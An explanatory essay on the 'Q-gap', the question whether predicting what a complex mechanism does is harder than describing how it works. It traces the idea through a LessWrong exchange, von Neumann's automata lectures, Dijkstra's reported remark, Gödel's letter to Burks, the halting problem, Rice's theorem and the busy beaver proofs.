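# The Q-gap: Is Predicting What a Complex Mechanism Does Harder Than Describing How It Works?

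## What is the Q-gap?

The Q-gap is the difference between knowing a system's basic structure and knowing its consequences, especially what the system will do. The informal name comes from rime, a pseudonymous user of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. *All of rime's Comments + Replies*, the forum's running list of that user's remarks, illustrates the gap with the game-playing program AlphaZero. A person can understand AlphaZero's structure well enough to build it and still be unable to predict what it can do. Someone who knows nothing about its construction but has a good statistical model of its results can forecast them better than any of its engineers.

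AlphaZero is a program from the company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (Quanta Magazine, 2018) described such systems as starting with zero knowledge of a game and becoming world-beating within hours. Earlier champion machines, such as the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, relied on human experience. DeepMind's engineers gave AlphaZero the rules of each game and a procedure for learning, but no instructions on how to play well.

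Chess ratings are a real example of the outsider's statistical model. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the standard Elo formula gives A an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.91. The formula uses no information about how a player chooses moves, and it works for both people and programs.

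### Mechanisms, algorithms and networks

A mechanism, such as a clock or a running program, is a set of parts whose arrangement and interaction produce some behaviour. An algorithm, such as long division, is a finite list of unambiguous instructions for getting from an input to a result.

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing precisely defined what an algorithm is. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with an endless tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule applies to one combination of the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head, and it fixes what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Suppose the tape holds a row of strokes, the head starts on the leftmost, and the machine has two rules. If the head reads a stroke, it leaves it and moves right. If it reads a blank, it writes a stroke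 and stops. This machine adds one. Its table is a complete account of how it works, but "adds one" appears nowhere in it, so a reader has to work that out. Mathematicians generally accept that for any algorithm, there is a Turing machine that can carry it out, which is why theorems about the limits of prediction are usually about Turing machines.

A neural network is a mechanism that takes in a list of numbers (a chess position in a numerical code, say) and passes them through layers of simple units. A typical unit multiplies each input x by a number w of its own, adds up the products and a constant b, and replaces a negative total with zero:

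output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

These numbers w and b are called weights, and a large network has billions of them. Engineers write the network's layout and the training procedure that sets the weights. In training, a program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from a target, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times.

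Anyone who has the network's layout and weights can compute its output for any input with ordinary arithmetic. In that sense, they have the whole description. But they may not know the learned algorithm, which is the procedure this arithmetic carries out. No engineer wrote that procedure, and it might involve counting pieces, looking ahead, or something chess players have no word for.

### The exchange under "Ideas of the Gaps"

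On 13 September 2022 another LessWrong user, Q Home, posted an essay called *Ideas of the Gaps*. It is mainly about a failure of communication in which people dismiss an idea because it resembles a different idea that applies at another level of the problem. One of its many examples draws on a distinction between predicting a process and predicting its outcome, made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who founded LessWrong. Someone playing against a strong chess computer cannot predict its moves but can predict that they will lose. Q Home added the reverse case, which Yudkowsky had left out, where an observer can predict each step but not the outcome, for instance because they don't have enough memory to keep track of all the steps.

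In a comment on the essay, rime related this pair of cases to a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who credited the thought to the mathematician John von Neumann. Dijkstra wrote that the workings of a simple mechanism are often easier to describe than its behaviour, but that with more complicated ones "it is usually the other way around". rime concluded that people who want to forecast something should study the complicated process directly behind it, while people who want to build or invent things do better to collect simple ideas from many fields, even though these yield fewer definite predictions at first.

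The name, the AlphaZero example and the definition come from a follow-up comment. The comment describes a computational gap between a system's fundamental parts and its consequences, and defines the Q-gap as "the distance between these two explanatory levels". Q Home replied by asking whether any well-known thinker had discussed the idea that something can make less specific predictions and yet be more general. In a later thread, rime named Q Home's post and Dijkstra's sentence as the inspiration for the Q-gap.

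### Two opposite claims

The AlphaZero example and Dijkstra's sentence make different points. In the example, the engineer knows how AlphaZero works but can't predict what it will do, while the statistician can predict what it will do but doesn't know how it works. This shows that someone can have either kind of knowledge without the other, but it doesn't show which kind is harder to get.

Dijkstra's sentence does rank them, and it makes the ranking depend on complexity: as mechanisms grow more complicated, describing what they do becomes the easier task. A reader could accept everything in the AlphaZero example and reject this. A reader could even accept the example and hold the opposite ranking, which is what von Neumann appears to have done in his lectures on automata (self-operating machines, real or imaginary). That leaves two theses under one name:

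- *Von Neumann's claim*: for very complicated automata, saying what they can do is harder than specifying or building them.
- *Dijkstra's version*: for complicated mechanisms, saying what they do is usually easier than saying how they work.

The engineer is weaker evidence for von Neumann, and the statistician for Dijkstra, than it first appears. The engineer's ignorance supports von Neumann only if finding out what AlphaZero can do takes more effort than building it did, and an engineer who has built the program can always run it and watch. The statistician's success supports Dijkstra only if finding out how AlphaZero works would have been harder than collecting the results of its games. That depends on what counts as knowing how it works. DeepMind published the layout and the training method in a scientific paper that a competent programmer can read in an afternoon, but no paper describes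 the learned algorithm.

"How it works" therefore needs a fixed meaning, and the natural one is a description of the parts and rules sufficient to build or run the mechanism. Knowing the learned algorithm goes beyond this description.

### Three senses of "what it does"

"What it does" is looser still. It can mean a mechanism's purpose, its typical or average result, or its exact response to every input.

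All three can be worked out for quicksort, a common method for putting a list in order. The program picks one element, moves the smaller elements in front of it and the larger ones behind it, and then does the same to each part until nothing remains to sort. The purpose is obvious. The exact response is also easy to state, because there is a short proof that the program correctly sorts any list it receives. Typical results matter when somebody asks about speed. A version that always picks the first element makes about 11,000 comparisons on average to sort a shuffled list of 1,000 different numbers. If the same list is already in order, it makes 499,500. Both figures can be derived from the code with a page of algebra, though few people would guess the second one from reading the code.

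AlphaZero illustrates how the three senses differ. Its purpose, to win at games, is easy to state. Ratings and match records describe its typical result. Anyone can compile them without examining how it works, although they hold only for opponents and conditions like those in the sample. Its exact response would be the move it makes in every possible position. Chess alone has more than 10^40 positions, so nobody can write out the full list of moves, and no short rule is known that would replace it.

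Much of the apparent conflict between the two theses could come from this ambiguity. If "what it does" means purpose, Dijkstra's version is close to a truism, since "it plays chess to win" is shorter than any account of the network. If it means the exact response to every input, von Neumann's claim is the natural one to believe. The theses conflict only if both use "what it does" in the same sense, and likewise "how it works". They seem most likely to conflict over typical results, which are neither trivial to state nor out of reach.

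### Why the idea attracts people, and who doubts it

The Q-gap is attractive partly because it makes sense of a common experience in AI, that of engineers whose own creations surprise or baffle them. Eric Jang, who trained in neural networks for robotics, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that he had always found it "very mysterious" that a network of only ten layers in AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, can stand in for a very deep search through possible continuations of the game. The mystery remained even as people got much better at building such programs. Jang pointed out that by 2020 KataGo, an open-source project, had cut the computing power needed to train a really strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40. People tend to group being baffled and being surprised together, but they fit different versions of the Q-gap. Jang knows what AlphaGo does and wants to know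 how it happens inside the network, which fits Dijkstra's version, while an engineer who knows the design and is surprised by the play fits von Neumann's claim.

The Q-gap matters in practice for mechanistic interpretability, where researchers use a network's weights and internal activity to try to work out the algorithm it has learned. Many of them hope this will help predict how the system will behave. If von Neumann's claim is true of the algorithms that networks learn, researchers might recover the whole algorithm in readable form and still face most of the work of finding out what it will do in a new situation. If Dijkstra's version is true instead, they might learn more about behaviour per hour of effort by testing the system from outside.

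In July 2023 rime used the Q-gap in an argument of this kind. On 9 July Johannes C. Mayer, an independent AI safety researcher, had posted a question on LessWrong titled "Where are the people building AGI in the non-dumb way?" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) Mayer wanted to know why nobody was trying to build an AGI that was understandable by design, made of small components that a person can follow, instead of training an opaque network and interpreting it afterwards. Mayer had talked to roughly 20 to 40 people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and found none with such a plan. Mayer's example of an understandable program was the sorting algorithm quicksort. Programmers can get a good sense of its properties by reading the code, and Mayer was fairly sure that some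 program equally open to inspection would be an AGI. One reply objected that probably fewer than 5% of software developers really understand even quicksort, if that includes understanding how it performs on awkward lists.

The objection from rime would apply even to a developer who understood every line. On whether an AGI could be legible in the way quicksort is, rime reported "semi-strong intuitions in the other direction" and traced them mainly to the Q-gap. In reply, Mayer doubted that the Q-gap makes sense at all. Mayer argued that a double pendulum is simple to describe but already hard to predict, and that adding complexity to such a system makes prediction only slightly harder. Mayer also argued that failures of prediction often result from a shortage of computing power, that complicated machines may seem easy to describe only because people build them for purposes they already have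 concepts for, and that a program may be complicated merely because its makers have not yet found the right solution.

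## What did von Neumann say, and did Dijkstra report it correctly?

At the Hixon Symposium on the brain, held in Pasadena in September 1948, von Neumann suggested that a sufficiently complicated object might be its own simplest description (*The General and Logical Theory of Automata*). He went further in lectures at the University of Illinois the next year, saying that above some level of complication, an automaton is simpler than a description of what it does. Dijkstra attributed the opposite view to him.

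The text of the Illinois lectures should be read with some caution, because von Neumann never finished it for print. Arthur Burks, a philosopher and logician who had worked with him on early computers, edited the lectures from a recording and notes after von Neumann's death, and put his own additions in brackets.

On both occasions von Neumann was comparing computing machines with the human nervous system, which is why he distrusted ordinary experience on this point. In 1948 he estimated that a computer had a few thousand or a few tens of thousands of working parts, and that the central nervous system had about ten billion neurons. Engineers had learned what they knew about describing machines from ones with roughly a millionth as many parts as the nervous system he wanted to understand.

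### Any behaviour that someone can describe exactly

Von Neumann's argument starts from a 1943 theorem by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts, which seems at first to make description the easy part. They replaced the nerve cell with a much simpler imaginary unit, the formal neuron. In von Neumann's version, it has excitatory inputs, inhibitory inputs and a threshold of 1 or 2. It fires one time-step later if and only if the number of active excitatory inputs reaches the threshold and no inhibitory input is active.

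Three formal neurons with threshold 1 are enough to ring a bell when exactly one of two buttons, a and b, is down. Button a excites the first neuron and inhibits the second, and button b does the reverse. Both neurons excite the third, which rings the bell. If only a is down, the first neuron fires and makes the third fire. If both are down, each button blocks the neuron that the other excites, so the bell does not ring.

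A similar method works for any finite list of input patterns. The designer builds a small group of neurons for each pattern that should produce an output, then connects every group to one final neuron that fires if any group does. A pattern in which every input is silent needs an extra neuron that keeps itself firing. Loops of neurons can store what happened earlier, so the patterns can also extend over time.

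McCulloch and Pitts concluded that a finite network of formal neurons can produce any behaviour that can be defined exactly in a finite number of words. Von Neumann thought the converse obvious, presumably because a network's diagram and firing rules are already an exact description in finitely many symbols. He took the result to refute the familiar claim that some human mental abilities can be fully described but are beyond any mechanism, since a complete description of such an ability would show that a network could have it.

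In Illinois von Neumann sketched a small network in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. It was a counterexample for people who called human behaviour non-quantitative, because they seemed to assume that the strengths in any quantitative mechanism must form a ranking without loops. Another of his circuits counted how often one stimulus followed another and changed its response when the count reached 256, a very simple kind of learning. He remarked that such circuits look complicated, but that drawing one is no harder than writing the sentence that describes what you want.

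So for small networks the two tasks are about equally hard, and such networks would give little support to either of the claims now called the Q-gap.

### Triangles and the visual brain

The theorem applies only to behaviour that someone has described. Von Neumann saw that it leaves two problems open. The first is whether the network for a given behaviour would be too large for the organism, which he left to physiologists. He was more interested in the second, whether people can describe every existing behaviour completely and unambiguously in words.

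Von Neumann's test case was recognizing a triangle. One line of school geometry describes a figure with three straight sides, whatever its size. But people also see a triangle when the sides are curved or have gaps, when only three dots mark the corners, or when there is shading with no outline. Each of these cases is easy to describe and add to the definition, but each makes the definition longer. Von Neumann admitted to a "vague and uncomfortable feeling" that a complete catalogue would be hopelessly long and still have unclear boundaries, though he allowed that somebody might be able to write it.

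Triangles are a tiny part of the shapes that people can recognise as similar, and similarity of shape is a tiny part of what von Neumann called visual analogy, which is seeing one thing as like another. He thought nobody could say whether defining visual analogy would take thousands, millions or an impractical number of volumes. In the Illinois version he added the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in an inkblot. What they see depends on their entire personality and history, so a complete account of how one person interprets pictures would have to include these.

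Von Neumann compared this hypothetical library with the part of the brain that handles vision. He roughly estimated that this part is about a fifth of the brain, or some two billion switching elements. A diagram of its wiring would be very large but finite, and might be smaller than the library. In 1948 he concluded that the wiring itself might be the simplest definition of visual analogy, in which case looking for a precise verbal one would be futile.

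Von Neumann made the general claim a year later. He said that a verbal description of what an automaton is supposed to do is normally simpler than its complete diagram, but he saw no reason why this must always hold. He thought formal logic gave grounds for expecting the reverse once automata become complicated enough. He suggested that vision might already have reached the stage "where doing a thing is quicker than describing it", because listing the circuit would take less time than describing all its functions under all conceivable conditions.

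The number of conditions alone can't explain the reversal. A grid of 10 by 10 dots, each black or white, can show 2^100 different pictures, or about 10^30, so nobody could list a circuit's response to each one. But a machine that adds two 50-digit binary numbers has as many possible inputs, and "the output is the sum" describes its response to all of them. Vision is different only if no comparably short rule covers the straight triangles, the curved ones, the three dots and everything else. Von Neumann had no proof of this. His evidence was that every attempted rule had to keep growing, which may reflect the state of geometry and psychology in 1948 as much as the nature of vision.

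The reversal also has a limit. Anyone with the circuit diagram can describe the behaviour exactly by writing "whatever this circuit does" and attaching the diagram. The shortest exact description of a behaviour is therefore at most a few words longer than the shortest diagram of a circuit that produces it. The suggestion that an object might be the simplest description of itself is consistent with this limit, since it means only that no shorter description exists. The bolder statement, that the object is simpler than the description, can be true only if some kinds of description don't count. Von Neumann did name a restriction in the 1948 paper, where he wrote of "the usual literary or formal-logical method" of describing things. On this reading, his thesis is about descriptions that explain a behaviour in terms of established concepts, without referring to the machinery.

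### The appeal to Turing and Gödel

Most of the second Illinois lecture is about formal neurons and Turing machines, which von Neumann presented as two approaches to the same subject. McCulloch and Pitts defined the parts and built up from them, while Turing defined how the whole automaton should function and left its parts unspecified.

Turing's great positive result was the universal machine, which reads a coded copy of another machine's table of rules, looks up each step in it, and produces the same output as that machine. A machine needs a certain minimum complexity to do this, whatever instructions it receives. Once it has that, one fixed machine can do anything that any automaton can, because any additional complexity goes into the instructions.

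Von Neumann also stated a negative result: no automaton can predict the behaviour of every other automaton. He worded it loosely, as predicting how many steps another machine will take to solve a problem that it can solve, but anyone can find that number by running the machine until it finishes. Burks offered a more exact version. He numbered all the machines, each with its starting tape, and defined n(t) as the number of steps that machine t takes to print its first zero, or 0 if it never prints one. No Turing machine can compute n(t) for every t, because it would then also settle whether any given machine ever prints a zero, and Turing had shown that to be impossible. The difficulty comes only from the machines that never print a zero, since n(t) for any other machine can be found by running it.

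Von Neumann then restated his earlier claim in its strongest form. He said that with simple objects, describing one or predicting its properties takes less effort than making one. In the more complicated areas of formal logic, however, he held that saying what an object can do is always "one order of magnitude harder" than producing it.

The recording was mangled at this point, and Burks told Gödel that he had reconstructed the wording as best he could, so the most quotable version of von Neumann's claim is also the least reliable. The direction of the claim is reliable, because it agrees with both the 1948 paper and the lecture's earlier passage about the visual brain, but the word "always" deserves less weight. "One order of magnitude" may not mean a factor of ten, because the next sentence is about logical types, and logicians use "order" for much the same thing.

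Logicians introduced types to avoid paradoxes. Individual things have the lowest type, classes of things have the next, then classes of classes, and so on. A circuit is an individual thing. Its behaviour is a class of pairs, each consisting of an input and the circuit's response, so the behaviour as a whole is one type higher. Von Neumann said it was a theorem of Gödel's that the description of an object is one type higher than the object and is "therefore asymptotically infinitely longer", though Burks put a question mark after "asymptotically". Von Neumann admitted at the time that he was twisting the theorem a little.

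Burks knew of no such theorem, and the two results of Gödel's that seemed closest both suggested the opposite. In the first, from 1931, Gödel numbered formulas in order to construct an arithmetical formula that can be neither proved nor disproved. A formula's number serves as a description of it. The undecidable formula amounts to "the formula with number n is not a theorem", where n is the undecidable formula's own number. A formula can refer to itself like this only if it contains a description of its own number that is shorter than the whole formula, so in this case the description is shorter than the object.

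The other candidate was a 1936 theorem about the lengths of proofs. It concerns a logical system and a larger one that extends it. For any computable function F, however fast it grows, some statement is provable in both systems, but the size of its shortest proof in the smaller system is greater than F applied to the size of its shortest proof in the larger one. Size is measured using Gödel's numbering. The theorem has the types and enormous ratios that von Neumann wanted, except that moving to a higher type makes the proofs shorter. Burks wrote to Gödel to ask what von Neumann could have meant.

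Gödel replied that he and von Neumann had never discussed it, so he could only guess. He thought von Neumann had neither of those theorems in mind. He thought it more likely that von Neumann meant the theorem that a complete account of a language cannot be given in that same language, because the language cannot define which of its own sentences are true. If a language rich enough for arithmetic could define this, a logician could use the definition to construct a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly if it were false. The logician Alfred Tarski had published the theorem in 1933, and Gödel had stated it in his 1934 Princeton lectures.

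Gödel thought this theorem does show that describing what a mechanism does is, in certain cases, more involved than describing the mechanism, in the sense that it requires "new and more abstract primitive terms". But he added that the theorem implies nothing about the number of symbols, and that describing what the mechanism does might well take fewer, as Burks had said.

A description can use more abstract terms than another and still be shorter. For example, the two-rule Turing machine that adds a stroke to a row of strokes has a table containing only strokes, blanks and movements. The description "adds one" uses the idea of a number, which is more abstract than anything in the table, but it is much shorter than the table. A theorem about the abstractness of the terms therefore can't support the inference von Neumann drew with his "therefore", that the description is infinitely longer.

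Gödel then offered him a better argument. No decision procedure predicts what the universal Turing machine will do on every tape, so a complete description of its behaviour would have to go through infinitely many cases one at a time. The description of the machine itself is finite, so the ratio of the first description to the second is infinite. If one sees the universal machine as the limiting case of finite mechanisms, the ratio for those mechanisms would presumably be large but finite. Gödel wrote that this "immediately leads to von Neumann's conjecture".

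Gödel acknowledged the assumption behind this argument, that a description is complete only if it is decidable, meaning that a fixed procedure can extract from it the answer to any question about the machine's behaviour. Without that condition, the universal machine has a very short description: it does whatever the machine encoded on its tape would do. Gödel thought the condition fit finitistic thinking, the school of mathematics that accepts only what one can check in finitely many steps, but someone outside that school could reasonably reject it.

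The step from the limiting case to finite mechanisms is weaker still. A brain of ten billion on-off neurons has a vast but finite number of states, so in principle a finite calculation would settle any question about what it does on a given input. The impossibility that makes the ratio infinite for the universal machine is therefore absent. Some of the difficulty might remain, because the calculations could be too long for anyone to finish, but Gödel gave no argument for how much, so "conjecture" was the right word. Von Neumann mostly used similar language. In 1948 he said it was "perfectly possible" that the visual brain is its own best description, and in 1949 that there was "a good deal of reason to suspect" it.

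### Dijkstra's sentence and its missing source

The quotation site Quotewise prints Dijkstra's remark in full, without a title or date. The remark opens by saying that von Neumann "draws attention to what seemed to him a contrast", words missing from rime's comment. Dijkstra then gives the familiar comparison, that it is easier to describe how a simple mechanism works than what it does, and that the reverse is true of complicated ones.

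Dijkstra reversed both halves of von Neumann's claim. Von Neumann held that describing what a machine does is easier than describing how it works when the machine is simple, and harder when it is complicated. The two men agree only that the order changes as mechanisms grow more complicated. In the passage about the visual brain, von Neumann compared a description of an automaton's functions with a complete diagram of the automaton, which correspond closely to Dijkstra's "what they do" and "how they work". Von Neumann sometimes made a different comparison, between talking about an object and building it, but that doesn't explain the reversal, because the visual brain passage also contradicts Dijkstra's version.

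Dijkstra wrote more than 1,300 numbered manuscripts, known by his initials as EWDs, and the one that contains the sentence has not been found. It is not in *On anthropomorphism in science* (1985), a talk to philosophers that would have been a natural place for it, nor in a 1976 paper on how to divide systems into parts. PrivacyTools' copy of the Wikiquote page *Edsger W. Dijkstra* gives sources for most of its quotations but doesn't include this one. No passage has been found in which von Neumann says what Dijkstra reports, either. He could have said it in conversation or in a less familiar text, but that would contradict two lectures he gave a year apart.

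The missing manuscript matters because Dijkstra wrote "what seemed to him a contrast", a phrase that a writer who fully agreed with von Neumann would be unlikely to use. Dijkstra may have gone on to argue that the contrast was an illusion, or that it depended on how well the mechanism was designed. If so, people who quote the sentence as Dijkstra's own opinion have stopped just before the part where he gave it.

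### Could both of them be right?

Dijkstra and von Neumann could both be right about complicated machines if Dijkstra meant a machine's purpose by "what it does" and von Neumann meant its complete behaviour.

Dijkstra used the phrases "what something does" and "how something works" for most of his career. In his slides for a 1973 talk in Geneva, which egdaylight transcribed from an archive for a website on Dijkstra's work, the first phrase means a thing's external properties and the second means its internal construction. Dijkstra wanted a strict separation between the two. His example was an action called "empty the whisky bottle". If the bottle is full or the drinker is drunk beforehand, then the drinker is drunk afterwards. These before and after conditions are what the action does, and they don't specify how the bottle gets emptied. egdaylight finds the same distinction in *Notes on Structured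 Programming*, where Dijkstra compared using a named operation in a program to using a theorem in mathematics. A mathematician who uses Pythagoras's theorem relies on what it states and can forget the proof.

"Specification" is a more accurate word for this than "purpose". Dijkstra's *A position paper on Software Reliability* describes a specification as a contract between a program's writer and its user. The contract states what running the program achieves, but not how. It has to be exact, which "it plays chess to win" is not, but it covers much less than everything the program does.

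Dijkstra's *The Effective Arrangement of Logical Systems* shows the gap between contract and complete behaviour with a small program that contains a deliberate mistake. The program should find the remainder when a whole number c is divided by another, d. It doubles d repeatedly for as long as the result is smaller than c. Then it halves the result repeatedly until it is back at d, and after each halving it subtracts the current value from what is left of c if that value fits. The contract is one short formula: if c is at least 0 and d is greater than 0, the answer is c mod d (the remainder). With c = 8 and d = 4, however, the doubling stops at 8, one step too soon. The program then halves 8 to 4, subtracts once, and leaves 4 instead of 0.

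A complete account of this program's behaviour is longer than its contract. The program gives the correct remainder, except that it gives d when c is exactly d times a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). The contract also omits some inputs. If d is 0 and c is positive, the program never stops, because doubling zero gives zero. If c is negative and d is positive, it returns c unchanged. Predicting the program's exact response requires all these details, though its author could say what the program was for without them.

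Machines also have behaviour outside their contracts. Dijkstra recalled that on the original IBM 650, a computer of the 1950s, one short loop of instructions blew a fuse. The manual didn't mention this, but programmers found out, and in at least one organisation they made use of it. Programmers there got back any reserved time they lost to a breakdown, so someone who hit a difficult bug ten minutes into their hour could run the loop and think about the bug while an engineer changed the fuse. Von Neumann would count blowing the fuse as part of what the machine does, whereas Dijkstra regarded it as a defect that the makers should remove rather than describe.

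The reconciliation therefore has some support. Dijkstra's "what" is a selection from the complete behaviour, chosen partly because it is short. He noted in the same paper that a theorem is of little use if its statement is longer than its proof. He applied a similar standard to software in his lecture *On the reliability of programs*. As PrivacyTools quotes it, a sizeable program is a reliable tool only if the documentation its user needs is much shorter than the program text. On this view, a complicated mechanism should be easier to describe by what it does than by how it works, and one that isn't is flawed. This doesn't establish whether most complicated mechanisms meet that standard.

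Von Neumann's example falls outside this scheme. "Recognises visual analogies" names a purpose for the visual brain, but it isn't a contract that anyone could check, because nobody has an exact definition of visual analogy apart from what people in fact see. He argues that there may be no such definition shorter than the brain itself. Dijkstra advised designers about a similar problem. He wrote that the set of inputs a component should accept must have a precise definition, and that if giving one is a serious problem, that is "a warning not to be ignored". A designer can respond by changing the component, which a scientist studying an existing eye and brain can't do.

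The reconciliation also doesn't account for the first half of Dijkstra's sentence. If "what they do" means purpose or contract, then simple mechanisms should have purposes that are harder to state than their workings. A lever might qualify, since one line explains how it works and people use it for many things. But a doorbell doesn't, and neither does the machine that adds one. Reading "what they do" as complete behaviour doesn't help either, because von Neumann thought simple machines were the ones whose behaviour is easy to describe.

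Von Neumann was not careful about the distinction himself. He described the normal case in terms of what an automaton is "supposed to do", which sounds like a purpose, but when he came to the visual brain he spoke of all its functions in all conceivable conditions. Some of the reversal he announced may therefore come from this change of meaning. A reader who kept to the first meaning throughout could easily conclude that a machine's purpose stays easy to state however complicated the machine becomes, which is close to the second half of what Dijkstra wrote.

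Even so, Dijkstra was reporting someone else's view, so his sentence could be true and the report still inaccurate. The simplest explanation is that he accidentally swapped "how they work" and "what they do". With the two phrases switched back, his sentence is a fair summary of the Illinois lecture, including the point that which of the two is easier to describe differs between simple and complicated machines. The mistake would have been easy to make and hard to notice, because the swapped version fit what he had been teaching programmers for years.

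## When is predicting a machine provably harder than describing it?

Von Neumann's appeal to Gödel was shaky, but his appeal to Turing was sound. A program's text completely describes how the program works, yet Turing proved that no single method can determine from the text, for every program, whether the program will ever stop. This theorem and related ones are the best support for von Neumann's claim, where "what a program does" means its exact response to an input.

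### The halting problem

Some programs stop and others run forever. Dijkstra's faulty remainder program never stops if d is 0 and c is positive. You can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but a program that is still running after a year might still stop later. A program that could determine from another program's text whether it stops would therefore be useful.

Suppose somebody has written one and named it H. It takes the text of any program p and any input x, and after a finite time it correctly outputs either "stops" or "runs forever". A contradiction follows in three steps:

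1. A program's text is a string of symbols, so a program can take another program's text as its input, or even its own.
2. With H available, it is easy to write a program D that does the opposite of what H predicts. D takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out what p does when its input is its own text. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.
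3. Now run D on its own text. If H outputs "stops" for this case, D runs forever. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

Logicians call this a diagonal argument. D is an ordinary program, only a few lines longer than H. A programmer could patch H to handle D, but the patched version would be a new program with its own D.

The theorem also holds for programs that take no input, because a single program can write down x and then run p on it.

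### Rice's theorem

In 1953, the logician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as adding one to every number. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every program whether that program has the property.

To see why, suppose that a program C could detect every program that adds one. For any program p and input x, we can write a new program that takes a number, runs p on x, ignores the result, and then adds one to the number. The new program adds one if p stops on x, and never outputs anything if p runs forever. Running C on the new program would therefore settle whether p stops on x, which no program can do in every case. A similar construction works for any other property of this kind.

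The Turing machine that adds a stroke to a row of strokes has two rules, and a reader can tell from them that it works. Rice's theorem is consistent with this because it rules out only a procedure that succeeds for every program. The theorem also applies only to properties of input-output behaviour, meaning that if two programs always give the same outputs for the same inputs, they must both have the property or both lack it. It doesn't cover a program's length or whether a program stops within 1,000 steps on a particular input, both of which are easy to check.

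In the blog post *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that in general we can't understand anything about what a Turing machine computes, but that people knew how most well-designed programs worked, or at least how they were supposed to work. Fortnow compared neural networks to Turing machines because people mostly have to study the inputs and outputs of both. This comparison isn't an application of the theorem. A network that passes its input once through a fixed number of layers always stops after a fixed amount of arithmetic, so there is no halting question to answer.

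### Predicting the next T steps

The halting theorem also doesn't apply to real computers, because their memories are finite. A computer with N bits of memory and no outside input must either stop or start repeating itself within 2^N steps, so running it that long would in principle show whether it halts. But for just 100 bits, that is about 10^30 steps.

A more practical question is whether program p stops on input x within T steps. We can answer it by running p for T steps, and a variant of the diagonal argument shows that no general method is much faster.

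Suppose H answers every question of this kind correctly. We can then write a program D that takes a pair (p, T), where p is a program and T is a number, and uses H to find out whether p stops within T steps when given that same pair as input. D loops forever if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no".

Now run D on the pair (D, T). H can't output "yes", because D would then run forever and H would be wrong. So H must output "no", after some number of steps t, and D then stops. D also spends c steps on bookkeeping, such as copying its input for H, so it stops after t + c steps. Since "no" is the correct output, D must have taken more than T steps:

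t + c > T, so t > T − c

The bookkeeping grows only with the length of D's text and the number of digits in T. If T is a trillion and c is ten thousand, H needs more than 999,999,990,000 steps to answer this question, although the question might fit on a few pages.

Running p has an overhead too, because a general method has to look up p's rule for each step before carrying it out. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) cites a standard result that a universal machine with several tapes can simulate T steps in about T log T steps. For a trillion steps, log T is about 40. The actual running time also includes a constant that depends on p and on the design of the universal machine. So the best general method takes at least T − c steps on its hardest questions, and it need not take much more than T log T.

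Similar reasoning proves that machines with slightly more time can solve more problems (the time hierarchy theorem). For example, some problems can be solved in about n² log² n steps on inputs of length n, but not in about n² steps.

These results don't depend on any unproved assumption, and they apply to finite runs. In his letter to Burks, Gödel moved from the universal machine to finite mechanisms without an argument, and the time-bounded theorem partly supplies one. But the theorem is about how long a calculation takes, whereas Gödel was comparing the lengths of two descriptions.

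### Busy beavers

D is an artificial program, built to defeat a particular H. The mathematician Tibor Radó found a more natural source of hard cases in 1962 with the busy beaver game. The game uses all the Turing machines with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, each started on a tape of zeros. Some never stop. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any that do.

The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. The fifth is 47,176,870, and this is the machine that reaches it:

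| State | If the head reads 0 | If the head reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, state B | write 1, go left, state C |
| B | write 1, go right, state C | write 1, go right, state B |
| C | write 1, go right, state D | write 0, go left, state E |
| D | write 1, go left, state A | write 1, go left, state D |
| E | stop | write 0, go left, state A |

The ten entries completely describe how the machine works. In its first seven steps, it writes 1s on four squares and then erases two of them, which gives little hint that it will run for another 47 million steps. It stops with 1s on 4,098 squares of the tape.

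No program can compute S(n) for every n. Such a program would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a tape of zeros. It could compute S(n) and run the n-state machine for that many steps, and if the machine was still running, it would never stop. Any number larger than S(n) would also work, so S(n) eventually outgrows every function that a program can compute.

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the winning five-state machine in 1989, and a modern computer can run it very quickly. Proving that it wins, however, meant showing that every other five-state machine either runs forever or halts no later. Each of the ten entries in a machine's table can be blank or hold one of 20 instructions, so there are 21^10 possible tables, or nearly 17 trillion. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had worked out S(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

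*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration proved this value. Tristan Stérin started the project, bbchallenge, in 2022, and most contributors had no academic affiliation. The group cut the list to 181,385,789 machines by leaving out tables that differ only in state names or in entries the machine never reaches. In 2024, a contributor with the pseudonym mxdys completed the proof in Coq, software that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

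Most of the proof consists of deciders, programs that each determine whether the machines in a large family ever stop. Nearly all of them search for a set of situations (the machine's state, the position of its head and the contents of its tape) that includes the starting situation, contains none where the machine stops, and can't be left by following the machine's rules. If such a set exists, the machine runs forever. A decider can therefore predict that a machine will never stop even if nobody knows which of those situations it will reach.

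The deciders failed on 13 machines, and each needed its own proof. One of them behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it settles into a loop, far more steps than any computer could run. Another has a table of ten entries, like the rest, but the proof of whether it stops takes almost 7,000 lines of Coq.

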